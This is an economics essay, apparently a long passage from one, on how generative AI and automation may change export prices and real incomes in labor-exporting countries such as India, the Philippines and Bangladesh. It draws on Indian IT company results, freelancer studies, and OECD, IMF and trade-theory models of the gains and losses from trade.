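As with commodities, a price cut makes an hour of work worth less only if the cut outweighs the gain in productivity. For services, whether it does depends partly on the type of contract. Suppose an Indian firm maintains a client's software. The work takes 1,000 hours a year at $30 an hour, so the client pays $30,000. AI tools then cut the time to 750 hours.

If the client pays by the hour, the bill falls 25% to $22,500. The firm still earns $30 an hour, so India loses only if the people who worked the other 250 hours can't find equally good work. If the contract has a fixed price, the firm keeps the whole $30,000 until the contract ends and earns $40 an hour. At renewal, the client may insist on a 30% price cut. The firm then receives $21,000, or $28 an hour, so an hour of Indian work buys less than it did before the tools arrived.

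Generative AI seems to be reducing the labor needed for Indian IT services, and clients seem to want the savings passed on to them. The brokerage Kotak reports that AI is reducing the hours firms can bill under hourly contracts, according to ANI's *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026). Tech Mahindra, a large Indian IT company, told investors that it is using AI to cut effort on fixed-price work. The bank Nomura gives the most specific estimate of the savings to clients, as summarized in webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). Before AI, clients typically got a discount of 15% to 25% when they renewed a contract, and they now save 25% to 40%.

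Output per hour has to rise by 33% after a 25% price cut, or by 67% after a 40% cut, for an hour of work to earn as much as before. The old discounts already required gains of 18% to 33%. Outsourcing contracts usually run for several years, which gives firms some time. Nomura does not estimate how much productivity has risen.

Nomura expects AI-related price cuts to reduce Indian IT companies' revenue by 3% to 4% in the year to March 2027. The reduction is much smaller than the discounts on renewed contracts because only some contracts come up for renewal each year. If a quarter of them did, and AI added 10 to 15 percentage points to the usual discount, revenue would fall by about 2.5% to 4%.

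Nomura thinks the drag could start to ease within two or three quarters, since much of the business has already gone through one round of cuts. The brokerage Systematix thinks the pressure may get worse before new AI projects make up for it, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services before new demand* (2026). AI models are still improving quickly, so more cuts may follow.

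### What company accounts add

India's five largest IT companies reported slow growth for July to September 2026. At constant exchange rates, revenue rose from a year earlier by 2.8% at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), 2.6% at HCLTech, 1.5% at Infosys, 0.6% at Wipro and 7.2% at Tech Mahindra, according to *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

Infosys had 332,542 employees at the end of September, only 551 more than a year before, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026). Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026) reports that HCLTech's workforce grew by 1.6% to 230,339. Revenue per employee rose by about 1% at both companies. This means the price of a given amount of work rose by about 1% if each employee did no more work than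 a year earlier, but fell by about 8% if each did 10% more. The companies' accounts are consistent with either case, because they include revenue and headcount but no measure of the work completed.

Revenue per employee is still useful because it is close to what a year of work earns abroad. If import prices rose by 3% over the same year, revenue per employee bought about 2% fewer imports. But this year-on-year comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect, since revenue per employee might have been even lower without AI.

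The recent hiring is weak evidence of demand. HCLTech cut 3,292 jobs in the June quarter and added 6,450 in the next one, almost all of them new graduates. The consultant Ramkumar Ramamoorthy notes in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) that Indian companies normally hire graduates at that time of year.

Operating margins are more encouraging. They stayed at 24% at TCS and 21% at Infosys, and rose at the other three companies. Margins would have shrunk if prices had fallen much faster than costs, so productivity may have kept pace with falling prices, as HCLTech claims. A weaker rupee also helped. IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026) reports that the rating agency Crisil expects the rupee to lose 5% to 7% of its value this financial year.

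For example, a firm earns $100 and spends $60 of it on wages in rupees. If the rupee falls by 6%, those wages cost $3.60 less. The firm can cut its price by 3.6%, about the size of Nomura's drag, and make the same profit in dollars. Its employees receive the same number of rupees, which now buy fewer imported goods. Margins can therefore stay steady while workers lose real income.

### How large the loss could be for India

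If all of Nomura's 3% to 4% were a price cut with no gain in productivity, and it applied to all of India's software exports, the country would lose about $7 billion to $9 billion a year. Software exports are roughly 6% of GDP, so by the real-income rule the loss is about 0.2% of GDP. Nomura forecasts that GDP will grow by 7.5% in the same year, so price cuts of this size cannot make India poorer than it was. However, several years of cuts would add up, and the calculation leaves out contracts that clients cancel.

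It is hard to tell whose growth is pushing prices down. In Bhagwati's case, the exporter's own expansion lowers prices, and Indian firms compete hard with each other using the same AI tools. Venu Lambu, who runs the IT company LTM, said that rivals were fighting for traditional large contracts at prices that were becoming "a bit unmanageable". But clients also have AI. Nasscom, the Indian industry association, says that some of them are taking work back in-house and that AI is narrowing India's advantage in labor costs, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). India's loss would then come from growth abroad, not from its own expansion as in Bhagwati's case.

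New kinds of work offset some of this. AI projects made up over 10% of TCS's revenue. Nasscom also expects cheaper software to attract smaller customers who previously could not afford custom programs. It is less hopeful about call centers, where automated systems take over routine calls.

### Evidence from individual workers

Online freelancers show the effect of AI sooner than large companies do because they work on short jobs, with no long contracts to protect them. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, compared freelancers on a large platform who did writing-related work with those whose work ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT launched, the writers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, and good past ratings did not protect them. These estimates suggest that the writers were also paid about 3% less per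 job.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, clients' advertisements for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to those for jobs that depend on manual skills. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid more on average, but losing simple, low-paid jobs raises the average even if the price of a given job stays the same.

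Both studies compare different kinds of work over the same months, so a general fall in clients' spending should largely cancel out. But they cover 2023 and earlier, when AI models were much weaker. They also measure what freelancers lost on one platform, and some of those freelancers live in rich countries.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied people who kept their jobs and used AI. It covered 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, working for an American software company that introduced a program to suggest replies. Agents received the program at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the program resolved 15% more problems per hour, and less experienced agents gained the most.

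At that rate, the price of a resolved problem can fall by 13% before an hour of the agent's work earns less, but a 25% cut would reduce those earnings. If the number of problems stayed the same, the company would need 13% fewer agents. Punongbayan expects cheaper service to attract some new clients, but perhaps not enough to keep employment growing as fast as output.

### Exposure and readiness in poorer countries

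India and the Philippines export an unusually large amount of office work for poorer countries. The International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank studied 135 countries with about two thirds of the world's workers (summarized in Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*). They find that jobs in rich countries are the most exposed to generative AI, because more people there do clerical and professional work. A separate World Bank study of 25 countries also finds the least exposure in low-income countries (described in the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*).

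Although average exposure to AI is low, job losses could arrive before the productivity gains. According to the ILO and World Bank paper, workers whose jobs AI could automate are often online already, even in poor countries, while many of those it could help lack reliable internet access. The exposed jobs also tend to be relatively good ones, such as clerical posts that have given women and young people a way into decent work.

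Export workers are an extreme case, since nobody can run a call center for foreign clients without a good internet connection. Their employers can install AI tools as quickly as anyone, but so can the clients. The exposure estimates cannot show whether adoption by employers or by clients has the larger effect, because they measure how much of a job AI could do and do not distinguish a bookkeeper for a local shop from one for a bank in London.

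### Other reasons for slower growth

**Weak demand and interest rates.** Growth in India's software exports fell from about 18% in 2022–23 to about 3% in 2023–24, according to the Reserve Bank's earlier surveys. Few companies were using generative AI for serious work that early. But the US Federal Reserve had raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, and companies tend to postpone software projects when borrowing costs more. Export growth then recovered as AI improved, which one would not expect if AI had caused the whole slowdown. Crisil attributes the current slow growth to both AI and weak spending by US and European clients. Accenture, the global industry leader, also expects slow growth.

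**Multinationals' own offices.** Many foreign companies have opened offices in India that do work they might otherwise have bought from TCS or Infosys. This takes revenue away from the Indian companies without reducing India's exports. The Reserve Bank does not count these offices separately, but it reports exports by type of company. The large listed Indian firms are public limited companies, while foreign companies' Indian offices are usually private limited companies. Between 2023–24 and 2025–26, exports rose by 22% for private limited companies and 7% for public limited companies. Private limited companies accounted for about four fifths of the total increase. Some of them are Indian-owned, so the figures only suggest that foreign companies' offices account for a significant part of it.

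This probably explains much of the gap between slow growth at the famous companies and steady growth in national exports. The effect may soon reverse, because Nomura expects some multinationals to sell their Indian offices to IT companies over the next year or two, which would raise those companies' revenue without adding to exports. Acquisitions are already raising the revenue they report. Prokerala's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) cites an estimate by BNP Paribas that, without acquisitions, revenue this year will probably be lower than last year's.

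American politicians have proposed a Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and the US telecommunications regulator has proposed rules to bring call center work home. Punongbayan thinks the prospect of such measures alone could lead clients to put off expanding in the Philippines, which would look like the effect of AI in the employment figures. India's exports to the US nevertheless grew by 10.5% in 2025–26, faster than its exports as a whole. Visa rules mostly affect staff who work at clients' premises abroad. These staff brought in $18.4 billion in 2025–26, 8% of the total, so stricter rules could directly affect only a small part of the business.

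None of these explanations accounts for the bigger discounts at renewal, which analysts attribute to AI. But the explanations do mean that slow revenue growth at a few companies is not a reliable measure of what AI has cost India.

### Data that would settle the question

The main missing statistic is a price index for a fixed piece of work, such as maintaining the same program for a year or resolving a thousand customer complaints of the same difficulty. Statistics offices would also need the hours each piece of work takes. With both, they could calculate what an hour of export work buys.

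Contract records would be the best source, because a renewed contract often covers similar work to the old one. The records would have to include the scope of the work, the hours and the price. Researchers could then separate the effect of AI from that of weak demand by comparing work that AI does well with work it does badly, for the same client in the same year. Offices owned by multinationals need separate treatment, since a company that buys from itself can choose the price.

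Estimating national income from this result would require two more figures. One is what exporters pay foreign suppliers for AI, which counts as a cost to the country in Levy Yeyati's model. The other is what people earn if an exporter lays them off or doesn't hire them. Tax or social security records could provide data on these earnings, as they did for Colombian workers exposed to American robots.

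## What calibrated trade models predict

Contract records could show how AI has changed the price of an hour's export work, but not how it will change national incomes. To estimate that, economists build a model of the world economy, choose its parameters to match actual trade, and then raise productivity in the industries that use AI. Most of these simulations predict gains for labor-exporting countries, though smaller ones than for rich countries. The exception is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) model in which machines replace unskilled workers and a poor country can become permanently poorer.

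### From input-output tables to incomes

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, uses a model that is typical in most respects. It starts from input-output tables for 2019, which record what households bought and what each of 45 industries in 76 countries bought from every other industry at home and abroad. The tables show, for example, how much a country's clothing makers spent on foreign fabric and on local accountants.

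They then work out how much more productive AI will make each industry in each country over ten years:

$$\text{gain} = \text{effect on tasks AI can help with} \times \text{share of such tasks} \times \text{rise in adoption}$$

In the model, AI raises productivity on a task by 30%, a cautious average from experiments in work such as customer service and coding. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve like those of computers and mobile phones. In the fastest scenario, the share of American firms that use AI in their main business rises by 57 percentage points, from 6%, and the share of Chilean firms rises by 28 points, from 1%. In an industry where AI can help with half of all tasks, productivity therefore rises by 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.57 = 8.6% in the US and by 4.2% in Chile.

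The modellers also need elasticities of substitution, which measure how much buyers change the mix of two things they buy when the relative price changes by 1%. Here households spend a fixed share of their budget on each industry's products, and firms can hardly replace one kind of input with another. Buyers switch more easily between countries that sell the same kind of product, especially a uniform one such as oil.

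A computer then searches for the prices and wages at which every market clears. Suppose software makes up 4% of a shirt factory's costs and becomes 10% cheaper. The factory's costs fall by 0.4%, competition forces it to pass the saving on to customers, and some buyers of other countries' shirts switch to its shirts. Wages adjust until everyone has a job again. Filippucci and colleagues multiply the resulting change in real income by 1.5 to allow for the extra investment that higher productivity attracts.

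### Robots that replace workers

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, built a smaller model for the IMF with one rich region and one poor one. Their "robots" include software as well as machines. A region's output is

$$Y = A K^{0.35}\left[\theta^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\theta)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}(bZ)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{0.65\,\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

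Here *K* is traditional capital, such as buildings, *L* is workers, *Z* is robots, *b* is robot productivity and *A* is the region's general productivity. The parameter *θ* sets the weight of workers relative to robots, and the elasticity *σ* measures how easily robots replace workers. Alonso and colleagues choose the parameters so that the rich region has 15 times the GDP per person of the poor one, roughly the gap between the US and low-income countries, and pays 4% of its income to owners of robots. They then double robot productivity in both regions.

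**Production shares.** Firms use more robots where workers are expensive. If *σ* is 3, the parameters imply that the rich region has about 2,800 times as many robots per worker as the poor region. Robots earn 4% of income in the rich region and about 0.02% in the poor region, so better robots matter much less there. In the long run, GDP rises by 39% in the rich region and by about 0.1% in the poor region.

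**Capital flows.** The poor region's GDP can fall before the long run is reached. Investors want to buy robots, and the factories and equipment that go with them, mainly in the rich region. This raises interest rates everywhere and draws savings out of the poor region. The parameters imply a normal interest rate of 4.2%, and capital loses 5% of its value a year to wear, so it has to earn 9.2%. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, capital has to earn 10.2%. The poor region then keeps about 15% less capital, and its GDP is about 5% lower until the rate comes down again.

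Alonso and colleagues find that GDP drops when *σ* is 3. They also find that wages fall further in the poor region than in the rich one and take longer to recover. Without capital flows, the drop in GDP almost disappears.

This temporary fall in GDP is not an equal loss of income, because people in the poor region earn interest on what they lend. In the long run they consume more than the region produces, and Alonso and colleagues note that better robots raise welfare in both regions of this basic model. But the model assumes that a single household owns everything in the region. In real poor countries, most workers have no foreign assets, so they would earn the lower wages and receive none of the interest.

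In the model, the poor region loses permanently only if there are two goods and two kinds of worker, skilled and unskilled. About 30% of workers in the rich region are skilled, but only 2% in the poor region, so the poor region exports the good that needs more unskilled labor. Robots replace only unskilled workers. When robots improve, unskilled wages in the rich region fall, so the rich region makes more of that good and its price drops, which worsens the poor region's terms of trade.

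The next table gives the long-run changes in GDP that follow from the published parameters. The two-good columns measure GDP in units of the good that needs more skill. They also assume that households split their budgets evenly between the goods, but an uneven split makes little difference.

| How easily robots replace workers (*σ*) | Rich region, one good | Poor region, one good | Rich region, two goods | Poor region, two goods |
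|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5% | +5% | +5% | +5% |
| 2 | +15% | +1% | +11% | −1% |
| 3 | +39% | +0.1% | +20% | −4% |

When *σ* is 3, the price of the poor region's export falls by about 2.7%. Because the region buys its capital goods with these exports, it also invests less and produces about 1.4% less. Residents buy some of the cheaper good themselves, which limits the fall in their GDP's purchasing power to about 3%. The journal version, *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2022), keeps the conclusion that this loss can be permanent.

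The poor region's loss comes almost entirely from growth abroad, because it uses few robots itself. The loss lasts even after capital has fully adjusted because skilled workers are scarce and take much of the gain, unlike in the basic Korinek–Stiglitz model, where the loss is temporary.

The evidence on *σ* is thin. Across 43 countries in 2010, manufacturers in a country with 1% higher wages used about 1.65% more robots per worker, which suggests that *σ* is above 1. Changes over time suggest a value near 3 if Argentina, Greece and Iran are excluded, but barely above 1 if they are included. In the table, the poor region goes from a clear gain to a loss somewhere between 1 and 2, well within the range of these estimates.

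The direction of the effect also depends on which workers the technology replaces. Alonso and colleagues note in a footnote that if robots replaced skilled workers, the price of the poor region's export would rise relative to its imports. This matters for generative AI, which mostly does office work.

### What cheaper office work does to a clothing exporter

In the simulations by Filippucci and colleagues, AI raises productivity by more than 10% over a decade in industries such as finance, software and telecommunications when firms adopt it quickly. In farming, fishing and wood products the gain can be as small as 1%. Prices fall roughly in line with productivity, so they fall most in finance, IT and professional services, while some of the smallest drops are in textiles.

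A country that exports clothing and imports a wide range of goods and services can therefore gain from better terms of trade. Suppose its clothing becomes 1% cheaper, the software, finance and similar services that make up a tenth of its import bill become 10% cheaper, and the goods that make up the rest become 1.5% cheaper. Its import prices then fall by 2.35% on average, and its terms of trade improve by about 1.35%. If it exports 30% of its GDP, its real income rises by about 0.4%, even if none of its own firms use AI.

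Judging by trade figures, the direct gain would usually be smaller. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) groups together the traded industries that AI affects most, including computers, medicines, air travel, finance and software. In its group of eight low-income countries, which includes Bangladesh and Cambodia, imports from these industries are worth 2.5% of GDP and exports 2.7%. If all these prices fell by 10%, the gain on imports and the loss on exports would roughly cancel out. In another group of mostly poor countries, imports are 3.1% of GDP and exports 1.2%, so the same price cut would raise real income by about 0.2%. Poor countries would also gain indirectly, since the price of an imported machine includes the cost of designing and financing it.

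India differs greatly because industries such as software and finance provide nearly 30% of its exports. As AI spreads, the prices of these exports fall much faster than the price of clothing. Filippucci and colleagues note that in a country that adopts AI quickly, higher output can raise real income even though export prices fall relative to import prices. Bhagwati described this process, but in these simulations prices do not fall far enough to make growth immiserizing.

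### How much each country gains

The next table shows how much AI adds to annual growth in real income per person in the three main scenarios by Filippucci and colleagues. The figure is lowest in the scenario where AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and highest where it spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

| Countries | Added growth, percentage points a year | Added income after ten years |
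|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Colombia | 0.03 to 0.2 | 0.3% to 2% |
| Indonesia and South Africa | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| India and China | 0.4 to 1 | 4% to 10% |
| US, Switzerland and Luxembourg | 0.4 to 1.2 | 4% to 13% |

Most of the gap in productivity gains between countries comes from assumed differences in how fast they adopt AI. If every country adopted it as fast as the US, AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth even in the countries that gain least, compared with 0.1 in the central scenario.

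But adoption is the least certain input for the countries that matter most here. Filippucci and colleagues had no comparable surveys for Mexico and Colombia, so they predicted current AI use from measures such as income, internet use and research spending. They estimate that 0.2% of Mexican firms use AI. One international survey suggests a smaller gap between Latin American and American firms, but it was conducted online and defined AI use more loosely.

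The same method puts AI use in India at 0.04% of firms, while several surveys suggest that use is higher there than in the US. The table assumes that use in India is 50% above the American level, or about 9% of firms. On the fastest curve, use in India reaches about 2% of firms after ten years if it starts at 0.04%, and almost 70% if it starts at 9%. India's large gain therefore depends almost entirely on which estimate is right.

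Filippucci and colleagues also test whether countries learn to use AI from their suppliers. When they base the strength of this effect on patent studies, it makes little difference. When they make it about six times as strong, Mexico's gain triples, because Mexico buys so much from the US. They chose the higher strength to make the four Latin American countries in the OECD catch up with the slowest adopters in the European Union, so the tripling shows what could happen if learning were that strong.

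### Domestic, foreign and competitiveness effects

Filippucci and colleagues split each country's gain into three parts. The domestic contribution sums the productivity gains in the country's own industries, weighting each by how much the country's consumption depends on that industry. The foreign contribution is the same sum for industries abroad. These two parts would equal the whole gain if buyers everywhere kept spending the same share of their money on each supplier. The remainder, the allocation effect, measures whether the country's producers become more or less competitive.

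If each country had only one kind of input, such as labor, the formula for the allocation effect would simplify to

$$\text{allocation effect} = m \times (\text{growth of home wages} - \text{growth of foreign wages})$$

where *m* is the share of the country's consumption that depends on foreign work. Suppose *m* is 0.3 and foreign productivity rises by 5%. The foreign contribution is 1.5%. If home producers lose customers and home wages fall by 4% relative to foreign wages, the allocation effect is −1.2%. The country gains 0.3% overall.

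Over ten years, foreign AI makes purchases cheaper for Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica by about 1% to 1.5% of their income, which is more than half of their total gain from AI. But they also have large negative allocation effects, because their firms adopt AI more slowly than their competitors do.

To find out whether a country can rely on foreign progress alone, Filippucci and colleagues reran the model for each country, assuming that its firms used no AI while everyone else's did. The median OECD country gained only 0.03 percentage points a year, or about 0.3% over a decade, because lost competitiveness cancelled almost all the benefit of cheaper imports.

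The loss of competitiveness was largest in countries that export what AI makes cheaper. Britain, which sells financial services, and Israel, which sells software, each lost about 0.2 points a year this way, a quarter of what each gained by adopting AI. Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia also lost a lot, because buyers of oil and minerals switch easily to a cheaper supplier.

In the simplified formula, a country that uses no AI gains *m* times the difference between the rise in foreign productivity and the fall in its relative wage. It becomes poorer only if its relative wage falls by more than foreign productivity rises. This can happen if foreign progress is concentrated in the goods the country sells, as Hicks argued about American progress after the Second World War. Productivity gains from office AI are not concentrated in clothing, so a garment exporter without AI should be fairly safe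 from an outright loss. A country that sells software or office services has much more to lose if its firms fall behind.

### Simulations for low-income countries

Most of the poorest clothing exporters are outside the OECD and the G20, so Filippucci and colleagues model some of them only roughly and do not publish results for them. Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF cover these countries as a group. Their model has fewer industries, but it follows each region year by year and includes investment, interest rates and exchange rates.

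The simulations scale each region's productivity gain by the share of its jobs that AI could affect and by an index of its readiness, which covers internet infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. They use a small and a large estimate of the gain, based on studies whose estimates differ by about a factor of ten. The next table gives the change in GDP after ten years.

| Region | Small productivity gain | Large productivity gain |
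|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries, including Bangladesh and Cambodia | +0.9% | +2.7% |
| Emerging Asia and Russia, including India, Vietnam and the Philippines | +1.0% | +3.0% |
| Other emerging economies, including Mexico and Brazil | +1.1% | +3.2% |
| China | +1.2% | +3.5% |
| EU and Switzerland | +1.5% | +4.4% |
| United States | +1.8% | +5.4% |

Low-income countries gain more than their own use of AI would suggest. When industries are weighted by their share of GDP, these countries get about a quarter of the American productivity gain, but their GDP rises by half as much as America's. Investment and trade account for the difference.

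AI also lowers the real value of rich countries' currencies, because it raises productivity most in their services, such as education and health care, and so lowers prices there. Imports from rich countries become cheaper for Bangladesh, but its workers become more expensive to foreign clothing brands. Cerutti and colleagues report GDP rather than real income, so their figures do not measure how much Bangladesh gains from cheaper imports.

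In another run, poor and emerging countries other than China have limited access to AI chips, data and software, which halves their productivity gains. Their GDP gains shrink by about one percentage point on average but remain positive, and the US gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. Better skills and infrastructure close only part of the gap with rich countries.

The most optimistic figures come from the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*. In its benchmark scenario, poor countries do not catch up in digital technology, and incomes in rich countries rise by 14%, according to a summary on the website of WITA, a trade association in Washington. In the scenarios where poor countries do catch up, GDP in low-income countries is 11% higher by 2040 with better policies and 15.3% higher if they also adopt the technology faster (Shipena, *AI trade gains could lift low-and middle-income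 economies*, 2025). The larger gain seems to correspond to a scenario described by eTrade for all, a development partnership, in which poorer countries halve their gap in digital infrastructure and use AI more widely.

The WTO projects gains for low-income countries at least four times as large as those of Cerutti and colleagues, partly because its projections cover a longer period. Its gains are also larger because it assumes that AI makes trade cheaper, for example by reducing paperwork and language barriers, and creates a large trade in AI services. As a result, trade grows by 34% to 37% in its projections. Cheaper trade helps exporters whatever they sell, so it offsets some of the harm from competition.

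### What it takes to produce a loss

Among these simulations, a country becomes permanently poorer only in the two-good model by Alonso and colleagues. This happens only if the new machines closely replace unskilled workers, the poor country specializes in a good that needs those workers, and it is too poor to use many of the machines itself. If the machines do not closely replace unskilled workers, the terms of trade do not fall.

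The OECD and IMF simulations model AI as raising productivity in each industry without favoring capital over labor. Every country that adopts AI therefore produces more with its existing workers, by assumption. A country can still lose, but only if price changes outweigh both its own productivity gain and the benefit of cheaper imports.

These simulations also leave out several ways in which AI could hurt labor exporters. Filippucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use AI to bring work such as customer service back home, but their model does not include this. It also omits what firms pay for AI, the source of the losses that Levy Yeyati calculates for Brazil and Mexico. Neither their model nor that of Cerutti and colleagues includes unemployment, so wage floors cannot put anyone out of work.

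Some omissions work in the opposite direction. Filippucci and colleagues also leave out AI translation, which could make it easier for small firms in poor countries to export. Their estimates of which tasks AI can do date from 2023, and AI has become much more capable since then, which raises both the possible gains from adopting it and the possible losses from falling behind. They also leave out robots, so the small fall in textile prices reflects office software and does not apply to automated sewing.

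The industry categories are too broad to show what happens to call centers, the labor-intensive service that AI threatens most directly. The tables that Filippucci and colleagues use group call centers with cleaning, security guards and equipment rental into one industry. Cerutti and colleagues treat that whole industry as non-traded, so their predicted gain for the region that includes the Philippines leaves out any fall in the price of its main service export.

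## If machines can do nearly all work

Most trade simulations of AI assume that people still do most of the world's work. If AI and robots could do nearly all of it, a labor-exporting economy would be selling something its customers could get from a machine. Nobody has observed such a world, so any estimate of what would happen to export prices, and how much a country could lose, has to come from theory.

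### How machines would set the price of exports

A shirt buyer will not pay much more for sewing by a person than for the same sewing by a machine. Once robots can sew, the cost of running one therefore limits what garment workers anywhere can earn.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by a philanthropic funder, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and does one person's job. The robot saves money in Seattle, where a worker costs $65,000 a year, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. A Seattle factory using these robots therefore cannot undercut a Malawian one. But if the cost of robots halves every three years, it reaches $2,000 after about 14 years. Leaving aside shipping and materials, Malawian exporters can then keep their customers only by paying workers less than $2,000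 a year, and less than $1,000 three years later.

The price of shirts would fall relative to things that machines cannot multiply, such as oil, copper and farmland. It may not fall relative to the tractors, phones and medicines that Malawi imports if robots make those cheaper too. The terms of trade would therefore worsen much more for a clothing exporter that imports fuel and grain than for one that imports mainly machinery.

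Owners of scarce resources would gain, as landowners do in Korinek and Stiglitz's long-run model, but it is less clear that poor countries would gain much from their resources. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and this share shows few signs of rising, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the new technologies to save resources as well as labor, which would hold down the prices of fuel and minerals.

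Trammell expects most of the gain to go to owners of capital. Today, adding machines ends up raising wages because machines need people to operate them. If machines can operate themselves, adding more no longer raises wages, and nearly all income eventually goes to the machines' owners. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing equipment for workers who had too little of it. Trammell argues that without this source of growth, countries' relative incomes would stay roughly proportional to their initial capital per person.

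This argument requires machines to replace people almost completely. As long as some important work still needs people, demand for that work rises as everything else gets cheaper, and labor's share of income could even grow. But that may not help a labor exporter. *We may miss the sweatshops*, a 2026 column in The Argument, points out that people may still want a human yoga teacher but do not care who made their socks. A country can sell yoga classes to foreigners only if the customers travel or the teachers emigrate.

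### The most a country can lose from trade

Suppose a garment worker's daily pay buys 10 kilos of rice, and the worker could instead grow 8 kilos a day. If the price of shirts falls by 30%, the pay buys only 7 kilos, and the worker does better by growing rice. The loss is then 2 kilos a day, even if the price of shirts falls further.

The same reasoning applies to a whole country under standard assumptions, which include competitive markets, full employment and balanced trade. The country can lose no more than it was gaining from trade, the limit behind Bhagwati and colleagues' reply to Samuelson. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a widely used class of models this limit depends on only two numbers:

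$$\text{largest loss} = 1-\lambda^{1/\varepsilon}$$

Here *λ* is the share of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity *ε* is the percentage by which spending on imports falls, relative to spending on domestic goods, when trade costs rise by 1%.

To see why this works, suppose a country spends 70% of its income on home goods and has a trade elasticity of 4. If imports become 1% more expensive relative to home goods, real income falls by 0.3%, since imports are 30% of spending. Spending on imports falls by 4% relative to spending on home goods, which raises the home share of spending by about 1.2%, from 0.70 to 0.708. The loss is therefore a quarter of the percentage rise in the home share. Adding up such steps until the home share reaches 1 gives a total loss of 8.5% from moving to autarky.

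| Share of spending on home goods | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 4 | Elasticity of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.7 | 16.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 15.9% | 8.3% |

The limit is high for countries that import a lot and cannot easily replace what they import. It is low for the United States, whose home share was 0.93 in 2000. Arkolakis and colleagues estimate the US gains from trade at 0.7% to 1.4% of income, using trade elasticities between 5 and 10.

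The same formula can measure a partial loss. If automation abroad reduces demand for a country's exports and its home share rises from 0.7 to 0.8, its real income has fallen by 3.3%. The formula could be useful for services such as call centers, whose export prices are hard to observe. But it works only if the country's own productivity has not changed, and call centers are adopting AI too.

### Why detailed models give a higher limit

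The simple formula treats all goods as one industry. Suppose a country spends half its budget on food and half on machinery, and produces 90% of its food but 10% of its machinery. Its overall home share is 0.5, so with an elasticity of 4 the simple formula gives a loss of 16%. Applying the formula to each industry separately gives 26%, because replacing nearly all the imported machinery would be very expensive. Levchenko and Zhang find that one-industry formulas understate the gains from trade most in countries whose productivity varies most between industries.

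Traded inputs raise the limit again, because home goods contain imported parts. Losing imports therefore makes home goods more expensive too, including those that other home producers buy as inputs. If purchased inputs are half of production costs, the exponent in the formula doubles, and a country with a home share of 0.7 loses 16% instead of 8.5%.

Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, calculated the loss from moving to autarky with 2008 data on 35 industries:

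| Country | One industry | 35 industries | 35 industries with traded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.4% | 4.6% | 9.2% |
| Indonesia | 2.9% | 5.5% | 13.1% |
| Mexico | 3.3% | 11.1% | 18.4% |
| Turkey | 2.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| Average of all economies studied | 4.4% | 15.3% | 26.9% |

A country whose income per person normally grows by 3% a year would need about 11 years to make up a 27% loss. Such a loss would be far larger than any economists have found from automation or competition with China, but it would happen only if the country lost all the benefits of trade.

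Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare cite two historical estimates that serve as rough checks. Japan hardly traded before it opened its ports in 1858, and Bernhofen and Brown used its prices from that time to estimate that trade was worth at most 5.4% to 9.1% of GDP. Irwin estimated that the American embargo of 1807 to 1809 cost about 5% of GDP. These figures are much smaller than the modern averages, but neither economy depended on imported fuel, medicine or microchips.

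### Where the limit gives little protection

**Essential imports.** In the example of food and machinery, lowering the elasticity for machinery from 4 to 1 raises the loss from 26% to 69%. If a country cannot make an essential good, it could lose its whole income under the formula. These large losses come partly from the assumption that people spend a fixed share of their budget on each industry, however expensive its products become. That assumption is unrealistic for toys, but more reasonable for insulin or for diesel in a country without oil. A 20% loss also does more harm in a country where many people can barely afford enough food.

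**Deficits and debt.** The formula covers income, but a country that receives remittances or loans spends more than it earns. Suppose a country spends 105 for every 100 of income. If its trade ends and the inflow stops, income falls by 8.5%, as in the earlier example, but spending falls by 12.9%.

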